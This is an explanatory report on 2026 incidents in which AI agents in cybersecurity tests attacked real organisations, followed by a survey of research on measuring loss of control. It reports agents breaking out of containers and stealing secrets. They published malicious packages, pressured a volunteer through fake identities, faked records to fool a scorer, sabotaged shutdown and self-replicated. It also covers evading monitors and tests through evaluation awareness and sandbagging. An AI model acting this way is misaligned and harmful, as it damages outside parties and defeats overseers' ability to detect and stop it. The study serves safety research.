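The agents kept working while staff investigated. They read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including some that belonged to the security tool, and broke out of their container onto the host machine. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model and had regained administrator access with keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory before their own runs ended.

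On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and told Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own investigation, and had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Without Hugging Face's records, OpenAI would probably have taken longer to learn that its agents had attacked anyone outside OpenAI.

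### What caused it, according to OpenAI

OpenAI puts much of the blame on tasks with no solution. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up, and the more reasoning they did, the more likely they were to find the board and join in.

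Training had also rewarded cheating. Developers improve agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a high score, even if that was cheating. This problem is known as reward hacking. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. When OpenAI later reviewed the main model's training, it found that this kind of probing had become more common over time.

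The messages had a similar origin. OpenAI trains some agents to divide up work through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool had learned to leave notes for one another in shared systems, and training had rewarded that too.

Agents influenced each other through the message board. One agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. But some agents left the board after concluding that the activity was clearly wrong, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

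The last cause OpenAI gives is missing safeguards. The tests ran without the instructions and filters that its customers' agents have, and without the monitors that check a model's written reasoning. In a later experiment, adding the customer version's software and instructions reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by up to a hundredfold.

### What outside investigators found

OpenAI let three researchers from METR, which tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' records at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Among 533 agents that had been on the board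 for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical.

The investigators disagree with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

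OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and the attack gained them nothing. They carried on for days after they had the answer because they misunderstood how they would be judged, even though a company might reasonably expect a cheating agent to stop at that point.

That belief also led them to tamper with evidence. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained faked results. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials aimed at the automatic scorer, and they saw no sign that the agents wanted to fool people. But investigators rely on the same records as the scorer, and the team could not rule out having missed subtler cases.

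The researchers also had to rely on AI for much of the reading, because the roughly 1,300 records were extremely long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken a minor part in the attack, and they say they might not have noticed if it had misled them. The totals and the general pattern are probably sound, since the researchers could check them against the messages, but accounts of what individual agents were thinking deserve more caution.

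Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, but not how that behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI responded. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* also notes that METR's review was never meant to be a full investigation of root causes. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what its staff saw in May and June and why they let the runs continue.

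### Four incidents at Anthropic

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, spread over six of 141,006 runs, in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. A fourth incident was found later.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of the test. This happened in four separate runs. The model took login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In each run it eventually recognised that the company was real, and continued.
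- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen real systems installed it during the hour or so before PyPI's own security removed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the target was real.
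- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

These models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other and left a connection open. The models therefore had no barrier to defeat, and they mostly used simple methods such as guessing weak passwords.

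Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began the review, and had identified the first three incidents by the next day. The oldest dated from April. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

This first search missed the January incident because the AI agent Anthropic used to look for runs with possible internet access overlooked a set of them. Staff found the gap in August while collecting records for METR, which has agreed to investigate all four incidents. In a later assessment, Anthropic describes a much wider search of about 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the four known incidents and no others as serious. This makes a fifth incident as serious unlikely, although the first search had also seemed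 complete.

### The British tests

AISI's agents, which had internet access from the start, took 19 unsanctioned actions. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most were part of an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. A single agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused the code.

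One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same test, along with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these instructions. The agents were supposed to work alone but had found a shared place to leave notes, as had happened at OpenAI.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff received an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, but it concedes that in several cases only an attentive person prevented it.

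### How long detection took

| Incident | Began | Recognised by the organisation running the agents | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: messages and internet access | 12 May | 19 July | 68 days | A security alert about login details |
| OpenAI: commands run at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Files left by the agents, matched with Hugging Face's findings |
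| Anthropic: Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months | Gathering records for METR |
| Anthropic: the other three | April at the earliest | 24 July | About 3 months for the oldest | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | A security alert about hidden traffic |

In the table, the time for OpenAI's messages runs until the alert that led the company to act, although some staff had already seen the message board in May and June.

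The alerts at OpenAI and AISI came from ordinary security tools, which look for signs such as network scans or strange traffic. Neither organisation was monitoring what the agents in these tests were trying to do. Ordinary tools work best when an intruder produces many of these signs, as OpenAI's agents did. Anthropic's models went out through an open connection and set off no alarm. Those incidents took the least skill and went unnoticed for longest.

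The incident rates also depend heavily on how much opportunity the agents had. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review involved an attack on a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, where every agent had internet access, 10 of 122 runs included an unsanctioned action, or about one in 12. The two organisations counted different things, and AISI's lower threshold for what to count explains part of the gap. But most of Anthropic's runs probably had no open internet connection, so its rate is weak evidence of what the models would do with one.

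### Faulty tests or misaligned models?

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" ("harness" is another word for scaffolding). In this view, the models did what the test asked but had false information about where they were. OpenAI calls its own agents' behaviour misaligned, but also attributes the incident to a rare combination of circumstances. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier calls what AISI saw "genie behavior", a name that fits both views and comes from the spirit in folk tales that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

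If faulty tests caused the behaviour, it should disappear once every task has a solution, the instructions specify what is off limits and the network is really closed. Different models should also go wrong about equally often in the same faulty test. If the models are misaligned instead, some should go wrong much more often than others under the same conditions. Misaligned models should also carry on when they have good evidence that a target is real, and behave similarly in work unrelated to hacking.

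Some of the evidence supports the first explanation. OpenAI's agents gathered around unsolvable tasks, and different software and instructions made them far less likely to attack infrastructure. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI says one possible cause is that nobody had told its agents what they must not do online.

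Other evidence is hard to explain by faulty tests alone. At AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The difference is large, though the comparison is rough because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. Some agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 more directly by replaying the PyPI incident from various points and editing the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but usually went ahead anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their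 surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would act this way on the real internet.

Anthropic changed its mind after this work. It now says that the models' reasoning was biased, because they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that they pursued tasks recklessly. It also regrets relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The research model that stopped by itself was less reassuring than it had seemed, because it continued the attack in most replays.

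Anthropic still considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to attack anything. OpenAI's records from May give some reason for doubt. They cover training runs with unfinished models, but the tasks were ordinary. The first agents that tried to get around their limits were filling in a spreadsheet and looking for protein data. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, found no way to set the time, and took full control of its computer to change it.

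The most likely explanation is that faulty tests put the models under pressure and gave them a way out, and the models' habits determined how they responded. Better tests would have prevented most of these incidents, but they would not protect a company whose coding agent encounters a bug it cannot fix with the files it has, on a server with a gap in the firewall. Broken tasks and badly configured networks are common in ordinary work.

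Pinsent Masons also reports a third explanation, that the disclosures were a stunt to advertise how powerful the models are. This does not fit Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible, or AISI, which is a government body and does not sell models.

### How serious were the incidents?

None of the incidents was a Strict loss of control on Apollo Research's three-band scale, because all of them ended and people can still stop the models involved. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI fall in the lowest band, Deviation, because the harm was limited and easy to stop.

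The Hugging Face incident probably belongs there too. Nobody has published a total cost, but nothing in either company's account suggests losses near the $1.4 billion at which the Bounded band begins. Apollo's scale uses cost as a proxy for persistence, but this incident was much harder to end than its cost implies. OpenAI's first attempt, on 5 July, kept the agents off the internet for less than three days. It tried again on 20 July but took until 23 July to shut down the family of models responsible, and on 29 July it found and stopped one more version that was still running.

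Other definitions give different answers. All the incidents would count under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which covers any system that goes beyond its intended scope. The answer is less clear under the EU Code's wording, because OpenAI could shut its agents down whenever it tried, but for weeks the people with the authority to do so did not realise they needed to.

The Institute for Security and Technology identifies two warning signs in the OpenAI case: the agents acquired resources without permission, and they pursued a goal that had drifted from the one their developers intended. It does not ask whether the case crossed a line. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, calls the case a "clear warning shot" and contrasts it with an earlier one in which Claude broke out of a sandbox. In the earlier case, a simulated user had told Claude to break out, while nobody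 told OpenAI's agents to leave their test environment. Claude also did not go on to attack anyone else.

Every incident ended, but only partly because people intervened. Hugging Face cut the agents off, and OpenAI and AISI stopped runs that were still going. But Anthropic's runs had finished on their own long before anyone looked at them, and many of OpenAI's agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. The agents were also trying to pass a test, and OpenAI found little sign that they tried to thwart human reviewers. Agents that tried to hide from people or keep running could be considerably harder to stop.

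## What could be measured to tell how close the line is?

Nobody can safely test how hard it would be to stop an agent that was trying to keep running, because the only complete test would be to lose control of one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, point out that loss of control can be fully observed only after it happens. Because evaluators can't measure uncontrollability directly, they measure what contributes to it: what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what people have given it access to.

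### Copying itself to another machine

Once a model has copied itself to another computer, switching off the first one no longer stops it. To make a copy without help, an agent has to get into another machine, transfer the model's weights and scaffolding, and start the copy.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had already crossed a red line on self-replication. A follow-up study in 2025 reported that an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, copied itself in 70% of attempts. But the researchers had given the agent direct access to the target machine, so it didn't have to break in.

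RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in 2025, divides self-replication into obtaining computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on a new machine and staying there. In 15 of its 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But the tasks were separate, and success at each one doesn't imply success at the whole sequence. If the stages were independent, an agent that completes each of the four half the time would get through all of them in about 6% of attempts.

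In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the steps as a single task. They told an agent to find a flaw in a web application, steal login details from the server behind it, and install a working copy of a model there. A run succeeded only if the copy answered requests.

| Model | What it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
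|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Another model | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Another model | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | Itself | 33% |

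The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. The percentages also leave out runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, and when those are counted, it produced a copy only 7% of the time. Excluding refusals is reasonable when measuring capability, since another user might find a way around them.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, and the model spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, breaking into each server through a different flaw. Nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment.

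*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which covers systems available up to mid-2025, rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it considered conflicted. These newer results make that rating out of date, since they show that models can now replicate from end to end when the target is weak. Palisade's targets each had one common flaw and no further defences, and nobody was trying to remove the copies. Even the smaller Qwen model ran on a data-centre graphics chip, which most ordinary servers lack, and the chip's owner might notice the extra work. How long a copy could survive while people were looking for it is still largely unmeasured.

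### Breaking into defended networks

Cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks built for practice attacks, can measure how well models do against stronger defences. The skills used in these attacks could also help an agent break out of its own container. AISI also tests for container escape directly with SandboxEscapeBench, which it introduced in March 2026.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build and secure a much harder test network, Zero Energy. This network follows many of the practices that defenders recommend, and its builders did not deliberately add a vulnerability for attackers to find.

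OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra soon solved the range. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

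The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were responding, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI intended. A company with an alert security team would be a harder target.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which the model had to find previously unreported flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite".

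AISI nevertheless thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A boundary that contained GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore not contain its successors.

### Working for longer without help

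An agent that can work unaided for longer can do more between human checks. METR measures this ability with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate. The length of a task is how long it takes skilled people, whom METR times on a large set of tasks, mostly in software.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

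Models do worse when success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is only partly reassuring for control, because breaking into a server has a checkable outcome, although staying hidden from investigators for months may depend more on judgement.

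Time horizons suggest how much warning a threshold could give. A regulator might want extra safeguards in place before agents can do a month's work alone, or about 167 hours. Going from 27 to 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, or nine to ten months at the current rate, which is a short time to write a rule, hire testers and build safeguards.

The estimate is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's figures to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In the regulator's case, such an error would move the date more than four months earlier or later.

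Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The largest disagreement is between estimates based on METR's chart and data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, which Naam (2026) compared in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% reliability, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real projects are messier than test tasks, which probably explains much of the gap. A time horizon is more useful to a regulator for tracking how fast capability is growing than for judging how long an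 agent can be left alone.

### What models tend to do

Researchers measure propensity by putting a model in a situation where it could do something forbidden and counting how often it does. The most direct test for this red line is whether a model will let people switch it off.

In 2025 Palisade gave several models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs, even though its instructions said to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the model was confused, because it also had instructions to finish the problems. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. Palisade later tested more models with clearer instructions, and some still interfered with the shutdown.

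The DeepMind result is good evidence against a fixed drive to survive. It is less reassuring for operators, who need the off switch to work even when their instructions are unclear. An engineer stopping a coding agent in an emergency won't have time to check whether her earlier instructions were ambiguous.

Models sometimes also protect each other. Bollinger and colleagues cite 2026 experiments by Potter and others in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to prevent its deletion, and deceived their overseers when monitoring seemed to be off. Air and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when under pressure and given access to a cluster of servers.

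Another propensity is reward hacking, which OpenAI blamed for part of the Hugging Face incident. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* found two independent studies of it with similar results. Models that had learned to exploit simple tasks sometimes went on to tamper directly with the researchers' scoring, and standard countermeasures did not fully remove the behaviour. The tampering was rare, and neither study showed that it arises under natural conditions.

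*Assessing the Empirical Evidence* examined 19 studies of eight properties, including self-preservation and strategic deception. Three of its authors independently rated whether each study measured what it was meant to, covered the whole property, and would apply outside the laboratory. They judged six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", a term that describes the strength of the evidence rather than the chance of harm. No study scored highly on applying outside the laboratory. This may be unavoidable for the most dangerous behaviours, because a fully realistic test could do real damage.

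Propensity also depends heavily on the model's instructions. AISI placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated work where it could tamper with public software that other people install. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model acted outside its task in 60 of 499 simulations (12%) when the instructions did not address internet use, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited it. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra acted outside its task more often than OpenAI's earlier models, so newer models aren't necessarily safer.

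These rates apply only to the situations researchers thought to build, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### What the system can reach

Access is easier to measure than capability or propensity because a company can list what its system has access to. Stix and colleagues suggest starting with the deployment context, meaning what the system is for and where it runs. The company would decide whether the setting is high-stakes, such as a power grid, the armed forces or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems.

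The company would then examine each affordance. For a coding agent that can send email, it would ask whether the task needs email at all, what the worst use of it would be, and whether permissions could rule that use out. Permissions should follow the principle of least privilege. The company would also have to weigh the time saved by letting the agent act without approval against the loss of oversight.

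An inventory of an agent's access can go out of date without the company deciding to change that access. A colleague might leave a cloud password in the billing folder, or a capable system might persuade its user to grant it more access, a risk that Stix and colleagues warn about in future systems. A useful inventory therefore records both what the company meant to give the agent and what the agent can actually reach, which someone has to test.

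Stix and colleagues extend the idea to society as a whole. They describe a "state of vulnerability" in which advanced AI systems have, or could obtain, enough capabilities, resources and access to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They expect society to reach this state eventually, because capabilities are growing and giving AI systems more access brings financial and strategic advantages. After that, safety would depend on indefinitely preventing every trigger or containing its effects.

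The concept explains why years without a disaster would not prove that a country was safe. It is less useful for measuring how close the line is, because Stix and colleagues do not specify how much capability or access would be enough. A government could still count the hospitals, ports and power companies that let AI agents act without approval, and track whether the number rises.

### Control as a feedback loop

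Listing what an agent can reach doesn't show whether people could correct it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* addresses this question with a method from aviation and other safety-critical industries. The method treats safety as a control problem, in which a controller has to keep a process within set limits and an accident happens when the control loop fails. The loop can fail even when every part works as designed.

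An analyst using the method starts with the losses to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. She then draws the loop of commands and feedback, identifies commands that would be unsafe, and looks for reasons why someone might give them or why a correct command might have no effect. Each part of the loop suggests something a company could measure:

| Part of the loop | For the coding agent | A possible measurement |
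|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Logs and alerts | Share of staged violations that reach the engineer |
| The controller's picture of the process | What the engineer believes the agent can reach | How often tests of the agent's access contradict her list |
| Actuators | The stop command and the power to cancel passwords | Share of drills in which every copy stops |
| Delays | Time to notice, decide and act | Hours from the first violation to a complete stop |

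In the incidents of 2026, Anthropic was wrong about what its agents could reach, while OpenAI received early warnings but did not act on them in time.

Delay may be the most informative of these measurements, because it can be compared with the speed of the AI system. OpenAI began stopping its agents five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In Palisade's experiment, a model needed about 54 minutes to produce each new copy, so six rounds of copying would fit into that delay. If every copy attacked one new server per round and always succeeded, there would be 64 copies by the time anyone acted. If one attempt in three succeeded, there would be about six. Real servers are harder to enter than Palisade's, but a company could use the same calculation to decide how quickly it must be able to respond.

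The framework has so far been worked out for a simple loop with one controller. It does not yet fully cover self-modifying systems or groups of agents, so it would have been hard to apply to the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board.

### The same model on both sides of a threshold

The coding agent shows how capability, propensity and access combine. Suppose it runs on Qwen3.6-27B, which is stored on the company's own server, and the company's threshold is a 10% chance that the agent could set up a working copy of itself on an outside machine if it tried.

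In Palisade's test, this model gained full control of the target in 58% of runs and produced a working copy in 33%, or about 57% of the runs in which it gained control. That second rate is a rough estimate of how often it could produce a copy if it already had a password and didn't need to break in.

| What the agent has | How it could reach an outside machine | Estimated chance of a working copy | Over the 10% threshold? |
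|---|---|---|---|
| No network access | It couldn't | 0% | No |
| Network access, with only well-defended servers in reach | By breaking in, which is assumed to fail | About 0% | No |
| Network access, with a weakly defended server in reach | By breaking in | 33% | Yes |
| Network access and a stored cloud password | By logging in | About 57% | Yes |

The model is identical in all four rows, so a regulator who tested only the model could not tell which side of the threshold it was on. Looking only at access would not show whether the agent could use that access. The second row is the least secure, because a better model might get past the defences. The first row assumes that the network really is closed.

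How often the danger would arise depends on the agent's propensity to leave its task. If that matched GPT-6 Astra's in AISI's simulations, the agent would make the attempt in about 12% of similar situations without a prohibition and 0.4% with one. With the stored password, it would succeed in about 7% of those situations without a prohibition and 0.2% with one. The company could delete the password the same day, which would reduce the chance of success further.

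### A single score for the risk

Huang and colleagues tried to combine such measurements into one number. They score a model from 29 sets of tasks on three factors: misaligned motive, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They then multiply the three:

loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Multiplying the scores keeps the total low if any one of them is low. With made-up scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the product is 0.06, whereas the average is a worrying 0.57. This fits the idea that a capable model with bad motives is still manageable if it can't hide what it does.

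To check the score, they ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases where a model could pursue a harmful goal while another AI monitored it. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the goal and the monitor missed it. Models with higher scores had more failures, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Capability alone did not explain the results. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini had more failures because it was better at evading the monitor.

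The correlation is encouraging, but it rests on only 13 models, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.54 and 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.57 when Huang and colleagues looked at individual scenarios, so the score is much better at ranking models than at predicting what a model will do in a given situation. They also built the scenarios from the same traits that the score measures. The study therefore shows that short, cheap tests can predict the results of longer simulations, but nobody can yet compare the score with real losses of control.

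The formula doesn't account for access, so a model would get the same score with or without the cloud password. A company would have to assess access separately.

### Could a company publish its probability of losing control?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in 2025 that AI companies calculate and publish the probability of losing control of a highly advanced system. He compared this to physicists checking, before the first nuclear test in 1945, whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Those physicists could calculate from physical theory how fast burning air would gain and lose energy, but no comparable theory predicts what a trained model will do.

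A company could still divide the question into parts:

P(loss of control) = P(the system is able) × P(it tries, if able) × P(nobody stops it, if it tries)

With invented values of 90%, 1% and 10%, the result is about 1 in 1,100. Tests can help estimate the first value, and drills can help estimate the third. The second is the problem, because if it might be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the result ranges from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 1.1 million, and a company could defend either figure.

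Testing can't easily narrow that range. If a model completes *n* independent runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. Even if none of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review had failed, they could have shown only that the rate was below about 1 in 47,000. In practice, runs are not fully independent, because copies of one model share the same flaws and, as OpenAI found, may influence each other.

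To avoid speculation, Stix and colleagues did not estimate how likely their scenarios are.

Supporters of Tegmark's proposal could reply that a rough number is better than none. Publishing one would force a company to state its assumptions, which outsiders could then challenge. But a company would benefit from a low number, and a figure such as "1 in 1.1 million" looks far more precise than the guess behind it. The proposal would work better if independent assessors made the estimate and had to publish the full range of their estimates.

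A company could more easily calculate and check a narrower probability, such as the chance that a particular model, with particular access, will leave its boundary during a week of work. Such failures are common enough to count. If a company had put the chance of an unsanctioned action at 1 in 1,000 runs and then found 10 in 122, as AISI did, the estimate would clearly be wrong. An estimate for permanent loss of control could not be corrected this way, because the first clear evidence that it was too low could be the event itself.

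## Why can tests miss a loss of control before it happens?

Tests can estimate how often an agent leaves its boundary, but the estimate is only useful if the agent behaves the same way in real use. It may not, because some models can recognise a test and some may deliberately perform below their ability. Testers can also fail to bring out a model's full ability. Even without these problems, the worst failures may be too rare to appear in a test of any practical size.

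### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models using 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about whether each one came from a test. A model's score was the probability that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors.

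These scores measure how well models can recognise a test when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted. Their written reasoning gives some idea of that. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming, and Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are minimums, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple statistical classifier that used the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale for all six.

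Suppose the coding agent leaves its task in 5% of real situations where it has the chance, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate is 1%. If a newer version recognises 99%, the measured rate falls to 0.05%, and the agent looks 20 times safer although it behaves no better in real use. Running more of the same tests would make the measured rate more precise but no closer to 5%.

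A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the model behaves badly because it has concluded that nothing in the test is real. The newer Claude models may have done this in Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident.

Evaluators often start by reading a model's reasoning and setting aside runs in which it mentions a test. Anthropic's researchers chose the main case studies for one audit this way, but wrote on the company's Alignment Science Blog that this was "far from enough to confidently rule out subtler forms" of awareness. A stronger method is to find the internal signal that accompanies the model recognising a test, weaken it and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, the first result was too favourable. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite several studies in which changing this signal altered safety-relevant behaviour. Outside testers who can only send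 the model messages can't use this method.

Testers can also measure how recognisable each test is and replace the most obvious ones, which is one purpose of EvalDetectBench. But a test can look more or less recognisable depending on which model produced the real sessions it is compared with, so testers have to choose those sessions carefully. Models from all three companies rated real sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as more natural than those by other models, and which model produced a session explained about 11% of the variation in ratings.

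### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is mainly a problem for capability tests, because a model that scores below a threshold avoids the safeguards that reaching it would require. A model could also sandbag because people want it to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that people could train a model to do badly on tests for dangerous abilities.

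One way to detect sandbagging comes from neuropsychology, where clinicians sometimes need to check whether a patient is faking an impairment. They give the patient a multiple-choice test, on which someone who really can't answer should do about as well as guessing. On a test of 200 questions with four options each, guessing gets about 50 right. It would give a score of 30 or lower less than once in a thousand tests, so a patient who scores that low probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

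*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour one answer position instead of avoiding the right answers. If right answers appear equally often in every position, favouring one position scores about 25%, the same as guessing, so the method does not detect the underperformance.

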